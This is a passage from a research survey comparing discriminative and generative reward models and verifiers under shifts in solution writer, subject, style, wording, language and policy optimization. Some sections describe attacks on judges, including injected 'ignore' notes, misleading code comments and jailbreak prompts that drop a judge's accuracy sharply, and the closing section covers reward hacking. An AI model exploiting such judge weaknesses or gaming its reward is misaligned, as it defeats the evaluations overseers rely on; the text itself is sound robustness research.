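Most of the out-of-distribution tests so far change the subject, the source of the prompts and the writer of the responses together. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, come closer to separating these changes. (This is a different group from the one that built LatentRM.) They trained discriminative and generative verifiers, which are reward models that judge whether a solution is correct. For each kind, they built one version that judges whole solutions and another that judges single steps.

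### Four verifiers under one protocol

In the main experiments, all four verifiers start from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its R1 model. They differ as follows:

- *Discriminative, whole solution:* a linear head gives the probability that the final answer is right.
- *Discriminative, step by step:* the head scores every step, and the lowest score becomes the score of the solution.
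- *Generative, whole solution:* the model writes a check of the solution, then answers "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether the answer is correct.
- *Generative, step by step:* the model labels each step correct or incorrect and stops at the first incorrect one. It answers "Yes" only if every step has passed.

For both generative verifiers, the score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over ten sampled analyses. The discriminative verifiers are trained on labels for single solutions, so they use binary cross-entropy loss instead of Bradley-Terry loss.

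The training data come from MMLU-Pro, a collection of ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law, history and engineering. For *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write up to 16 solutions to each of 5,750 questions, about 84,000 in total. A program can check the final answers against the key. To label the steps, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was given the correct answer and looked for the first mistake in each solution. Zeng and colleagues checked 90 of its judgments by hand and estimated that it had labelled about 75% of the solutions correctly. The step-by-step verifiers therefore learn from much noisier labels than the whole-solution verifiers do.

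### New solution writers

The main test uses 2,063 other MMLU-Pro questions from the same 14 subjects, so the subjects are in-distribution and only the model writing the solutions changes. Lee and colleagues tested the verifiers on solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote the training solutions, and by four other models. The table gives best-of-16 accuracy, the percentage of questions for which the verifier's top choice among 16 solutions has the right answer. The verifiers' figures are means over five training runs.

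| Solution writer | One random solution | Majority vote | Discriminative, whole | Discriminative, steps | Generative, whole | Generative, steps | At least one of 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 50.3 | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 40.4 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0 | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 84.2 |
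| Gemma 2 9B | 52.4 | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 90.2 |

The generative whole-solution verifier is the best of the four for every writer, and Lee and colleagues call it the most robust. But its lead over the discriminative whole-solution verifier is largest on solutions by the familiar writer, at about 5 points, and falls to between 2.1 and 4.2 points on the four new writers. These figures therefore provide no evidence that it transfers better to new writers.

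Comparing raw percentage points may be misleading, because the possible improvement differs between answer-writing models. A perfect verifier would raise accuracy from 50.3% to 85.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 52.4% to 73.2% for Gemma. As a share of the possible improvement, the generative verifier's lead is 14% for the familiar model and 10%, 8%, 13% and 16% for the new ones, in the order of the table. The lead still doesn't generally increase on new models. Both verifiers achieve a smaller share of the possible improvement on the 70B model's solutions than on the 8B model's. The discriminative verifier's share falls from 41% to 26%, and the generative verifier's from 55% to 42%.

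The generative step-by-step verifier has no such lead. Averaged over the five answer-writing models, its best-of-16 accuracy is 65.5%, compared with 65.6% and 65.4% for the two discriminative verifiers. With four solutions to choose from, it is 1.6 points behind the discriminative whole-solution verifier. Like the best verifier, it writes out its reasoning and gives its verdict in tokens, so neither feature is enough to produce an advantage.

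The in-distribution result also differs from results on preference data. In the LatentRM experiments by Sanwoo Lee and colleagues, the scalar model beat the generative one in every subject on familiar data. A verifier can work out the one right answer to a multiple-choice question, but preference labels partly reflect annotators' tastes, which a scalar model seems to learn more easily.

### New sources of questions

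Lee and colleagues also tested the MMLU-Pro verifiers on three benchmarks not used in training: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MedQA (medical exams) and LEXam (law exams). Their subjects partly overlap with those of MMLU-Pro's training questions, which include 500 on law, 456 on health and about 1,400 on physics, chemistry and biology. These benchmarks therefore mostly test a change in the source and difficulty of the questions, and the study never tests a verifier on a subject entirely absent from its training.

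On GPQA-Diamond, the generative whole-solution verifier again did best. On the medical and legal exams, both generative verifiers clearly beat both discriminative ones. The generative step-by-step verifier's lead is the more informative result because it had no such lead on MMLU-Pro. The exams used solutions from only SmolLM3 and Gemma, since the other three models did worse than random guessing. On MMLU-Pro questions answered by the same two models, the generative step-by-step verifier was 1.5 points behind the discriminative whole-solution verifier for one model and 0.3 points ahead for the other. It therefore did better relative to the discriminative verifier on the exams, as the claim about transfer predicts. The comparison is imperfect because the MMLU-Pro figures average over all 14 subjects, and the gap on law and health questions alone may be different.

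Lee and colleagues connect this result to how much data each kind of verifier needs. They trained a separate verifier of each kind for each subject and tested it on that subject. Compared with training on all 14 subjects, the discriminative verifiers lost a lot of accuracy, while the generative ones lost little or even gained some. This suggests that discriminative verifiers rely heavily on examples from other subjects when their own has few, as with history, which has only 81 training questions. The experiment doesn't measure transfer to a new subject, because no subject is held out.

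The variety of those examples matters as well as their number. Zeng and colleagues trained one discriminative step-by-step verifier on the mathematics part of their data and another on an equally large random sample from all subjects. The verifier trained on the mixed data did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it.

### Errors that compound over steps

Checking every step cancels the advantage of written reasoning, possibly because a solution passes only if all of its steps pass, so small errors add up. If a verifier accepts each correct step with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it accepts a fully correct 4-step solution 81% of the time ($0.95^4$) but a fully correct 20-step solution only 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$).

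A verifier that multiplies its step scores can rank a short, flawed solution above a long, correct one. Suppose it gives 0.95 to each correct step. A 4-step solution with one mistake, which gets an uncertain 0.5, scores $0.95^3 \times 0.5 = 0.43$. A flawless 20-step solution scores only $0.95^{20} = 0.36$. Some of the MMLU-Pro solutions have more than 100 steps.

Lee and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Write $\Delta$ for the error in the logarithm of a solution's score. When step scores are multiplied, their logarithms add, so $\Delta$ is the sum of the errors at the $T$ steps. If the errors fluctuate with an average variance of at least $\sigma^2$, and only steps at most $k$ apart have related errors, then

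$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \geq (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$$

The constant $\rho$ limits how much nearby errors can cancel. With independent errors, $\rho = 0$ and the bound is $\sigma^2 T$. For $\sigma = 0.1$, the typical error is then at least 0.2 over 4 steps, which puts the score off by a factor of about 1.2, and at least 0.5 over 25 steps, a factor of about 1.6. For a generative verifier, the random sampling of its analysis adds a term to $\sigma^2$.

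The companion theorem bounds the error of whole-solution verifiers by a constant, whatever the length of the solution. But this follows almost directly from the assumption that the variance of their error doesn't grow with length. That is the question in dispute, and only experiments can settle it. The theorem for step-by-step verifiers also assumes that the step scores are multiplied, whereas the discriminative verifier in the experiments takes the lowest one.

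The experiments partly support the compounding explanation. Both step-by-step verifiers lost accuracy relative to the whole-solution ones as solutions got longer. But if compounding were the only cause, both should also have improved less over a majority vote in subjects with longer solutions. Across the 14 subjects, the correlation between average solution length and that improvement was −0.61 for the generative step-by-step verifier and only −0.06 for the discriminative one.

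Lee and colleagues also present evidence from ProcessBench, a mathematics benchmark in which 15.3% of the solutions contain a wrong step but still reach the right answer. Step-by-step verifiers did particularly badly on these solutions, and larger ones did worse than smaller ones. I find this evidence less convincing, because the test counts all of these solutions as correct, so a verifier that misses the mistake gets full credit. The whole-solution verifiers do use the intermediate steps, though, since their accuracy fell sharply when Lee and colleagues replaced those steps with steps from other solutions.

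### Filtering that removes long solutions

The other explanation applies only to the generative verifiers, which need written analyses to learn from. QwQ-32B wrote four analyses of each training solution, and Lee and colleagues kept only those whose judgments agreed with the labels. For the whole-solution verifier, a single "Yes" or "No" had to agree. For the step-by-step verifier, every step label up to the first mistake had to agree, which, as before, becomes less likely as solutions get longer. If QwQ-32B agrees with each label 95% of the time, 81% of analyses are kept for 4-step solutions and 36% for 20-step solutions.

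Filtering kept about 51% of the analyses for the whole-solution verifier and 28% for the step-by-step one. The step-by-step verifier therefore trained mainly on short solutions. Lee and colleagues measured the mismatch in length between training and test solutions with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average number of steps one would have to add to or remove from each training solution to match the lengths in the test set. The distance was 0.2 steps before filtering. After filtering, it was 0.5 for the whole-solution verifier and 3.1 for the step-by-step one. In engineering, the step-by-step verifier's distance was 12.7.

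Subjects with a larger mismatch showed smaller gains from the generative step-by-step verifier, with a correlation of −0.63. This may reflect the correlation with length, because subjects with long solutions also lose the most analyses.

Changing the filter is a better test, and its result is mostly negative. A looser rule raised the share of surviving analyses from 28% to 45.5% and reduced the distance from 3.1 to 2.0 steps. On solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, best-of-16 accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%, compared with 70.0% for the whole-solution verifier. Relabelling the steps with Gemini 2.0 Flash helped just as little. The looser rule removed a third of the mismatch but closed only about a tenth of the accuracy gap, so the filter is probably not the main cause.

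Part of the remaining gap may arise because the generative step-by-step verifier is trained on solutions only up to their first mistake but tested on whole solutions. Lee and colleagues didn't test a version without this difference. The quality of the step labels probably matters too. When they trained the verifiers on mathematics solutions with human step labels, the generative step-by-step verifier beat both discriminative verifiers and came close to the generative whole-solution verifier.

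### Analyses written by a stronger model

The comparison between the two kinds of verifier has a serious confound. The discriminative verifiers learn only from labels, whereas the generative ones also learn from analyses written by QwQ-32B, a model with more than twice as many parameters. The generative whole-solution verifier trained on about 172,000 of these analyses, which may have taught it facts about law or chemistry, or a way of checking solutions that a right-or-wrong label can't convey. Its 5-point lead could come from its teacher instead of its design. Think-RM's results make this plausible, since nearly all of that judge's out-of-distribution gain came from imitating the same teacher's long reasoning.

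The step-by-step verifier had the same teacher and gained no advantage on MMLU-Pro, so the teacher's text isn't sufficient by itself. There is also some evidence that such text teaches procedure more than knowledge. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that untrained reasoning models often failed as verifiers because they got stuck in loops or solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution. Training on 1,000 analyses by an earlier version of QwQ-32B greatly improved their accuracy, raising the smallest model's F1 score by more than 70 points. A thousand examples can hardly contain much new mathematics, but they can show a model how to go through a solution and when to stop.

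Two further experiments would help separate the effect of the teacher from the effect of the design. In one, the generative verifier would learn only from analyses it had written itself, as Mahan and colleagues' STaR judges did. In the other, a linear head would learn from QwQ-32B's average verdict on each solution, which conveys some of the teacher's judgment without its text.

### Training on mathematics alone

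Before Lee and colleagues' study, researchers had trained verifiers on mathematics and tested them on harder or different problems. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used grade-school word problems for training and harder mathematics for testing. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 32 solutions to each test problem, and 9-billion-parameter Gemma verifiers chose among them. The generative verifier in the table wrote out its reasoning and averaged over 32 analyses.

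| MMLU test | Generative lead | Generative | Discriminative | One random solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 0.5 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 80.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 1.3 | 76.1 | 74.8 | 52.2 |
| College mathematics | 3.1 | 56.1 | 53.0 | 47.6 |
| Abstract algebra | 3.5 | 53.5 | 50.0 | 37.9 |

Generative reward models outperform discriminative ones by a wider margin on tests that differ more from grade-school problems, which is consistent with better transfer. However, the evidence is weak because the last two tests have only 100 questions each, and accuracy on the first is above 90%, which leaves little room for a difference.

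Written reasoning can help a verifier catch mistakes, as in one example from the MATH collection of competition problems. A solution simplified $-1 + 3(x-8)/2$ to $3x/2 - 23/2$, although the constant should be −13. The discriminative verifier scored the solution 0.83, while the generative one redid the algebra, found the mistake and scored it 0.44. A version of the generative verifier that answered "Yes" or "No" without reasoning performed about as well as the discriminative verifier or slightly better, so most of the benefit came from the written reasoning.

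Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the analyses used to train these Gemma verifiers, and it was given a correct solution when writing them. The trained verifiers outperformed Gemini itself when it judged zero-shot with the same number of votes. They can't have gained this ability just by imitating Gemini's unaided judgments, but they may have benefited from the correct solutions Gemini was given.

Moving from mathematics to an unrelated subject is a harder test, and discriminative verifiers do poorly on it. Zeng and colleagues used the scores of a leading discriminative verifier, trained on mathematics, to weight a vote among 16 solutions. This raised accuracy over an unweighted vote by 4.8 points in mathematics and 2.9 in physics, but by less than 0.4 in law, history and philosophy. Accuracy in law was only 36%, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

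Khalifa and colleagues ran this kind of test with both designs, starting from the same 14-billion-parameter base model that Lee and colleagues used. They trained their step-by-step generative verifier on the 1,000 analyses, which cover about 8,000 step labels, and the discriminative verifier on all 712,000 labels in the same mathematics dataset. The generative verifier was better or about equal on competition mathematics and similar problems. It led by 8 points on physics questions from GPQA-Diamond and by 4.5 points on programming problems.

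This is the most direct evidence that a generative verifier transfers better to a new subject, and it comes from the same step-by-step design that gave no advantage on MMLU-Pro. Human step labels are a likely reason the two results differ. However, the tests are small, and the leads amount to about seven of 86 physics questions and nine of 200 programming problems. The discriminative verifier was also trained on nearly 90 times as much data, so it may have transferred badly because it had specialized more in mathematics.

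The cleanest design would leave out one subject at a time, train both kinds of verifier on the rest and test them on the missing subject. No 2026 study appears to have done this for both kinds. *TrajAD* (2026) comes close with a verifier that detects errors in AI agents' action records. After training on mathematics, reasoning, coding and web tasks, the verifier beat an untrained baseline on embodied tasks, in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated environment. Detecting faulty records transferred better than locating the faulty step. The experiment did not compare the verifier with a scalar model. Lee and colleagues have published their code and data, so researchers could train all four of their verifiers on 13 MMLU-Pro subjects and test them on the fourteenth.

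## Transfer to new response styles, wordings and languages

A reward model can fail on a familiar subject if the responses differ in length, formatting, phrasing or language from those it trained on, even when their quality is the same. Razin and colleagues found that verdict tokens and linear heads performed about equally on paraphrased and translated responses, but none of their models reasoned in writing. Judges that do reason in writing have a clear advantage when the worse response has the more impressive style. There is much weaker evidence that they have an advantage on reworded or translated responses.

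### How a reward model learns to reward style

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) divide the attributes of a response into causal and spurious ones. Causal attributes, such as factual accuracy and relevance, determine its quality. Spurious attributes, such as length and formatting, only tend to accompany quality in the training data. They assume that causal attributes would still be linked to quality if the annotators or response writers changed, but that length might not be.

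Preference training does not distinguish between the two groups. Each step moves a linear head's weights away from the representation of the rejected response and towards that of the chosen one. Suppose the two responses in every pair differ in length by the same amount $\ell$, and the chosen one is longer in a share $p$ of the pairs. If all steps are equally large, the average change in the weight on length is proportional to $(2p-1)\ell$. This is zero at $p = 0.5$, but at $p = 0.6$ it is proportional to $0.2\ell$, and the head learns to reward length. The loss for a verdict token has the same form, so it does not prevent this either.

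Test data can contain such cues too. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) points out that in RewardBench's mathematics problems, the right solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, while the wrong one always puts it under the heading "# Answer". A model could get every problem right by recognizing the box.

A test reveals a reward model's preference for a style only if the wrong answer has that style and the right answer doesn't. Suppose a model scores a right answer 0.6 points above a wrong one for its content, and adds 0.8 points for Markdown formatting. The right answer wins by 1.4 points if only it has the formatting, and by 0.6 if both answers do, so the model would look perfect on either test. If only the wrong answer has the formatting, the right answer loses by 0.2 points.

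### When the wrong answer looks better

RM-Bench contains all three kinds of pair. The table gives results for the models that Lee and colleagues compared in the LatentRM paper, all built on Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

| RM-Bench pairs | Untrained judge | Scalar | Generative | Multitask hybrid | LatentRM hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (right response more elaborate) | 86.9 | 86.7 | 86.2 | 82.0 | 83.5 |
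| Normal (same style) | 79.7 | 78.7 | 81.9 | 82.9 | 83.6 |
| Hard (wrong response more elaborate) | 66.7 | 61.6 | 75.9 | 80.1 | 81.3 |
| Easy minus hard | 20.2 | 25.1 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

The trained generative model is 0.5 points behind the scalar model on easy pairs, 3.2 ahead on normal ones and 14.3 ahead on hard ones. Normal pairs test only the judgment of content, so most of the lead on hard pairs seems to come from giving less weight to style. Judging content and discounting style are not fully separable, though, because a model that gives more weight to a difference in content can get more hard pairs right even if it favors Markdown as much as another model does.

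The generative model's lead on RM-Bench comes almost entirely from mathematics. A judge that has worked out the answer itself should be less influenced by formatting. In open-ended chat, where there is often no answer to work out, the generative model's lead averages only 3.1 points. Lee and colleagues don't break the hard pairs down by subject, so their results don't show how well the judge resists style when it can't check the content.

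Much of the judge's lead over the scalar model on hard pairs comes from training. The untrained judge leads by 5.1 points, and reinforcement learning adds another 9.2 while slightly lowering accuracy on easy pairs. But a tenth of the training examples came from OffsetBias, a dataset designed to correct judges' biases, so some of the 9.2 points may come from that data rather than from learning to reason better.

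The scalar model was trained on the same OffsetBias examples and learned them better. Its rank correlation on held-out pairs corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%, compared with 85% for the generative model. But on RM-Bench's hard pairs, it scored below the judge with no preference training. What it learned about bias evidently didn't transfer well to new style cues.

The hybrids' results suggest that the linear head isn't the cause. Both hybrids use one, but it takes a written analysis as input along with the responses, and their accuracy hardly depends on which response looks better. They also score 3 to 5 points lower than the scalar model on easy pairs, as one would expect of models that don't reward formatting.

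*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of reasoning more directly by running the same Qwen3 weights with and without it. Another model made the worse response in each pair wordier. On these pairs, the 4-billion-parameter judge's average consistency was 73.9% without reasoning and 83.5% with it. On RewardBench's trick instructions, the figures were 59.5% and 71.9%. The judge had no preference training, so the gain comes from the reasoning alone, but the paper did not include a scalar model for comparison.

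A model's reasoning can also rest on style. In the advertising example from Wang, Liu and colleagues, o3-mini reached the right verdict by praising emoji and clear labels. They also found that Gemini 3 Flash was about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro, but its reasons matched those of human annotators much less often.

### Rewrites that keep the meaning

Wu and colleagues built reWordBench by applying 28 transformations to RewardBench. Some are fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases and speech recognition errors. The rest target code, mathematics or safety questions. None of the transformations should change which response is better. Wu and colleagues tested seven leading scalar models and three generative ones. They took the generative models' verdicts from the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B", so the results don't cover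 verdicts reached through written reasoning.

They concluded that both kinds are similarly brittle. Two of the models are easier to compare because they share a developer and a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, though their training data may differ. The table gives their accuracy before and after six of the rewrites.

| Rewrite | Skywork-Reward (scalar) | Skywork-Critic (verdict token) |
|---|---|---|
| One random letter replaced in 30% of words | 91 → 85 | 89 → 84 |
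| Prompt encoded by shifting each letter 13 places | 91 → 66 | 92 → 77 |
| Right response pasted above the prompt, with a note to ignore it | 91 → 82 | 92 → 79 |
| Formats of the mathematics answers swapped | 95 → 73 | 95 → 80 |
| Wrong code added after the right code, and vice versa | 93 → 15 | 97 → 62 |
| "# bad" after each line of right code, "# good" after wrong code | 93 → 22 | 97 → 21 |

The verdict-token model is more robust to encoded prompts, swapped formats and added code. The added code never runs because it comes after the program has returned its result. The scalar model's 15% suggests it judges mostly by whichever program comes last. But the verdict-token model's performance drops more when a response appears above the prompt, and misleading comments fool both models completely.

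Ordinary paraphrasing also hurts performance, taking the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward from 91% to 75% and the 70-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Critic from 92% to 82%. Skywork-Critic's smaller loss may be due to its size rather than its use of verdict tokens. It is almost nine times as large as Skywork-Reward, and a scalar model with 20 billion parameters lost only 8 points.

Srivastava and colleagues made a matched comparison by training a Bradley-Terry model and a pairwise verdict-token model from Gemma 2 9B on the same UltraFeedback pairs, three times each. They also trained both kinds of model on an enlarged dataset called Crome. Wu and colleagues had not released their benchmark, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from the published instructions.

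| Training data | Model | UltraFeedback (ID) | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Bradley-Terry | 74.6 | 79.1 | 61.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Verdict token | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| Crome | Bradley-Terry | 74.0 | 85.5 | 69.8 |
| Crome | Verdict token | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |

With plain UltraFeedback, the two models perform equally well in distribution, so gaps on other tests can be read as differences in transfer. The verdict-token model leads by 2.1 points on RewardBench but trails by 1.5 points on the rewritten version, so the verdict token helped with new prompts but not with new wording. With Crome, the verdict-token model leads on both tests.

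The training data had a much larger effect than the kind of model. Crome raised accuracy on reWordBench by 8.3 points for the Bradley-Terry model and 12.7 for the verdict-token model. To build it, Gemini 2.0 Flash picked out five qualities that matter for an answer, then rewrote answers to make them better or worse in one quality at a time. These rewrites teach the model what should affect the score. Other added examples teach it what shouldn't, by attaching two answers to an unrelated question and labelling them a tie. The loss for a tie is

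$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. This is the label-smoothing loss from GRAM with $\epsilon = 0.5$, and it is lowest when the scores are equal. If a model has learned to like bullet points, for example, a tie between two irrelevant answers penalizes it for preferring the one with bullets.

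Crome is about 3.5 times as large as the original dataset, but size alone doesn't explain the gain. An older method that added a similar amount of data reached only 65.7% with the Bradley-Terry model and 64.7% with the verdict token. The quality of the rewrites also seems to matter. When the smaller Gemma 3 27B wrote them instead of Gemini, the verdict-token model scored 67.9%.

Wu and colleagues made a scalar model more robust with a simpler change. They paraphrased each training response $y$ into $\tilde{y}$ and penalized any difference between the two scores:

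$$\mathcal{L} = (r(x,y) - s)^2 + \alpha\,(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y}))^2$$

Here $s$ is the annotators' score and $\alpha$, set to 10, controls the strength of the penalty. The average loss of accuracy under rewriting fell from 15.3 to 7.9 points on ordinary chat and from 20.7 to 15.8 on reasoning. Most of this improvement came from transformations the model had never trained on. But accuracy on the original questions fell from 93.6% to 90.5% for chat and from 84.6% to 78.9% for safety. A scalar model can therefore become much less sensitive to wording without becoming generative, though it loses some accuracy on the unaltered test.

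### Other languages

In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) report the result most favorable to generative models. They translated RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate and removed items that didn't translate well. After corrections, native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish agreed with at least 94% of the labels. Among the 25 reward models tested, generative models scored 3% lower on average than in English, and 6% lower at worst. Scalar and implicit reward models scored more than 8% lower on average, and more than 13% lower at worst.

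These averages compare very different models. The leading generative models included GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, while the two best scalar models had 7 and 8 billion parameters. The fairest comparison for these scalar models in the top ten is Gemma 2 9B, a zero-shot judge of similar size. The table shows how many points each model lost between English and the average of the other languages.

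| RewardBench section | Gemma 2 9B (zero-shot) | URM Llama 3.1 8B (scalar) | BTRM Qwen 2 7B (scalar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.6 | 20.8 | 10.3 |
| Trick instructions | 6.5 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Safety | 4.8 | 3.4 | 11.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.6 | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| Mean | 3.1 | 9.7 | 7.7 |

The gap remains between models of similar size, but more than half of URM's drop in accuracy comes from chat. Gemma and URM average 76.6% and 76.2% accuracy across the 23 languages. Gemma's accuracy varies little between languages. URM scores higher than Gemma in Spanish (79.8% against 77.6%) but much lower in Hebrew (64.0% against 75.0%).

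The models still have different base models, which may have seen very different amounts of Hebrew in pretraining. Some of URM's drop may also come from losing what it gained from preference training in English, whereas Gemma, as a zero-shot judge, had no such gain to lose. Razin and colleagues' matched models showed no clear advantage for the verdict token on translated responses. The difference on M-RewardBench therefore probably comes more from the base models and preference training than from the read-out. Translation quality also accounts for some of the measured loss, since better translations raised scores by 1 to 3%.

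Written reasoning improves judgments in other languages, but apparently no more than in English. Jayarao and colleagues ran their 4-billion-parameter judge on a fifth of M-RewardBench. Reasoning raised its average accuracy from 75.6% to 84.5%, a gain of 8.9 points. On the English original, the same calculation gives a rise from 79.1% to 89.7%, a gain of 10.6. The judge therefore lost slightly more accuracy outside English with reasoning (5.2 points) than without it (3.5), though the difference is small enough to be sampling noise. Reasoning helped in every language, with gains ranging from 4.8 points in Simplified Chinese to 13.1 in Persian.

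The need to write out reasoning may limit how well generative judges transfer to new languages. *mR3* (2025), which trains reasoning judges for many languages, notes that many language models struggle to write coherent reasoning in languages with little training data. Scalar models have also improved. *CroCo* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model built on Qwen3 8B, and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 judge both outperform the models from the original M-RewardBench study. A scalar model can evidently work well across languages if it has a good base model and good training data.

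### Response order and the judging prompt

Generative judges take more than the prompt and one response as input, which gives them some weaknesses that scalar models mostly avoid. One is position bias in pairwise judges, whose verdicts can depend on the order of the two responses. In Jayarao and colleagues' tests on RewardBench, the 4-billion-parameter judge gave the same verdict in both orders for 83.4% of pairs without reasoning and 91.3% with it. Nearly all the improvement came on harder material. Consistency rose from 76.4% to 96.4% on mathematics and code but stayed at 95.3% on ordinary chat.

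That judge had no preference training, but training does not reliably remove the bias. J1's 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge, which was trained by reinforcement learning, was 11.7 points more accurate on JudgeBench with the responses in one order than in the other, so its verdict must have changed on at least 11.7% of pairs. Averaging over both orders removes the bias but doubles the computation. Judging each response separately also avoids the bias, and J1 lost little accuracy by doing so.

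The wording of the judging prompt also matters. When Jayarao and colleagues gave the 4-billion-parameter judge a list of safety criteria, its accuracy on RewardBench's safety section rose from 84.2% to 95.3%. Written reasoning raised it only to 87.7%. Similar criteria lowered the accuracy of the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, from 47.8% to 44.0%. A reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's score on reasoning questions from 77.1% to 85.7%, but lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's safety score by almost 4 points.

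A difference of 11 points between two prompts is larger than most gaps between generative and scalar models, so a generative judge's benchmark result depends partly on its prompt. This sensitivity is useful under a distribution shift because a developer can describe a new standard to the judge in a few sentences, whereas a scalar model needs new training data. The safety result probably overstates this benefit, because Jayarao and colleagues wrote separate criteria for each part of RewardBench and could fit them to what each part tests.

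Irrelevant remarks in the input can also change a judge's verdict. When Jayarao and colleagues added a claim that 90% of people preferred one of the responses, the judge's consistency was 86.6% without reasoning and 91.8% with it. But on trick instructions, a note naming the supposed writer of a response affected the judge with reasoning slightly more than the one without.

The text being evaluated can interfere in the same way, because the judge reads it together with its instructions. Wu and colleagues placed known jailbreak prompts, which try to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules, before RewardBench's safety questions. Two of these prompts reduced the accuracy of Self-taught Evaluator, a generative judge with 70 billion parameters, from 91% to 8% and 12%. The same two prompts lowered the accuracy of the Skywork-Critic models by no more than 3 points, so generative judges can be robust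 to them. Two of the seven scalar models lost between 31 and 55 points. Generative judges also sometimes give high scores to responses with almost no content.

There is little evidence on whether preference training makes judges less sensitive to their prompts. An easy test would be to train a judge with one prompt and evaluate it with several others, before and after training.

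## Transfer to responses from a model being optimized

The tests so far used fixed collections of responses. In RLHF, the policy (the language model being trained) keeps changing, so the reward model soon has to judge responses unlike any in its training data. Unlike a change of subject or language, this shift specifically favors the reward model's errors, because training makes responses that the reward model overrates more common.

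### How optimization finds errors

Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that leads the reward model to give it a top score. A benchmark of random responses would hardly detect this. Best-of-16 sampling would select a flawed response for 1.6% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 sampling would do so for 63%. Reinforcement learning can raise the rate further, because each update makes the flawed responses more likely in the next round. When the reward keeps rising while true quality falls, researchers call this reward over-optimization or reward hacking.

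Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a large "gold" reward model that stood in for human annotators. Smaller proxy reward models learned from the gold model's labels. The researchers then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and later fell. They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the new and the original policy give to the new policy's responses. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

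$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To see why, let $u$ be the share of the original policy's responses that score below a given response. For a random response, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ responses, $u$ has density $n u^{n-1}$, so the KL divergence is the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ under that density, or $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. The average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, so the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With 54 responses, it is 3.99 − 0.98 = 3.01.

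Even a perfect reward model has a limited effect at a given divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, assume that the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that optimization can't raise average quality by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of preference comparisons used to train the reward model, and $p$ is the probability that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. At $K = 3$, the limit is about 2.4 standard deviations. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithmic term, further optimization can't raise the limit and risks over-optimization. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$. Aouad and colleagues used only scalar proxies, so their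 results don't show whether a generative model could get closer to the limit with the same data.

### Best-of-n and PPO with GRAM

Wang and colleagues compared GRAM with its baselines in a best-of-n test. Each reward model chose among up to 244 responses that Llama 3.1 8B had written to prompts from AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, which corresponds to KL divergences of up to 4.5. Two other reward models, a proxy and an oracle, then scored the chosen responses. The proxy was trained on 40,000 Unified-Feedback pairs, so its scores measure how well a choice fits the familiar labels. The oracle was trained on AlpacaFarm preferences, which match the test prompts more closely.

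The scalar model's choices got high proxy scores but lower oracle scores, consistent with its pairwise accuracy, which was higher on familiar data than elsewhere. GRAM's choices scored well on both. The baselines' oracle scores began to fall once the KL divergence passed 3, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 54 responses, and GRAM's fell less.

The proxy and the oracle are both scalar models with 8 billion parameters. The high proxy scores are weak evidence about the scalar model, because the proxy shares that model's architecture, loss and data source. The oracle also has a linear head, so any bias towards a scalar model's choices would have worked against GRAM, which makes GRAM's lead in oracle scores more credible. However, the baselines with falling oracle scores include generative models without GRAM's unlabelled training stage, so a verdict token alone doesn't seem to prevent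 over-optimization.

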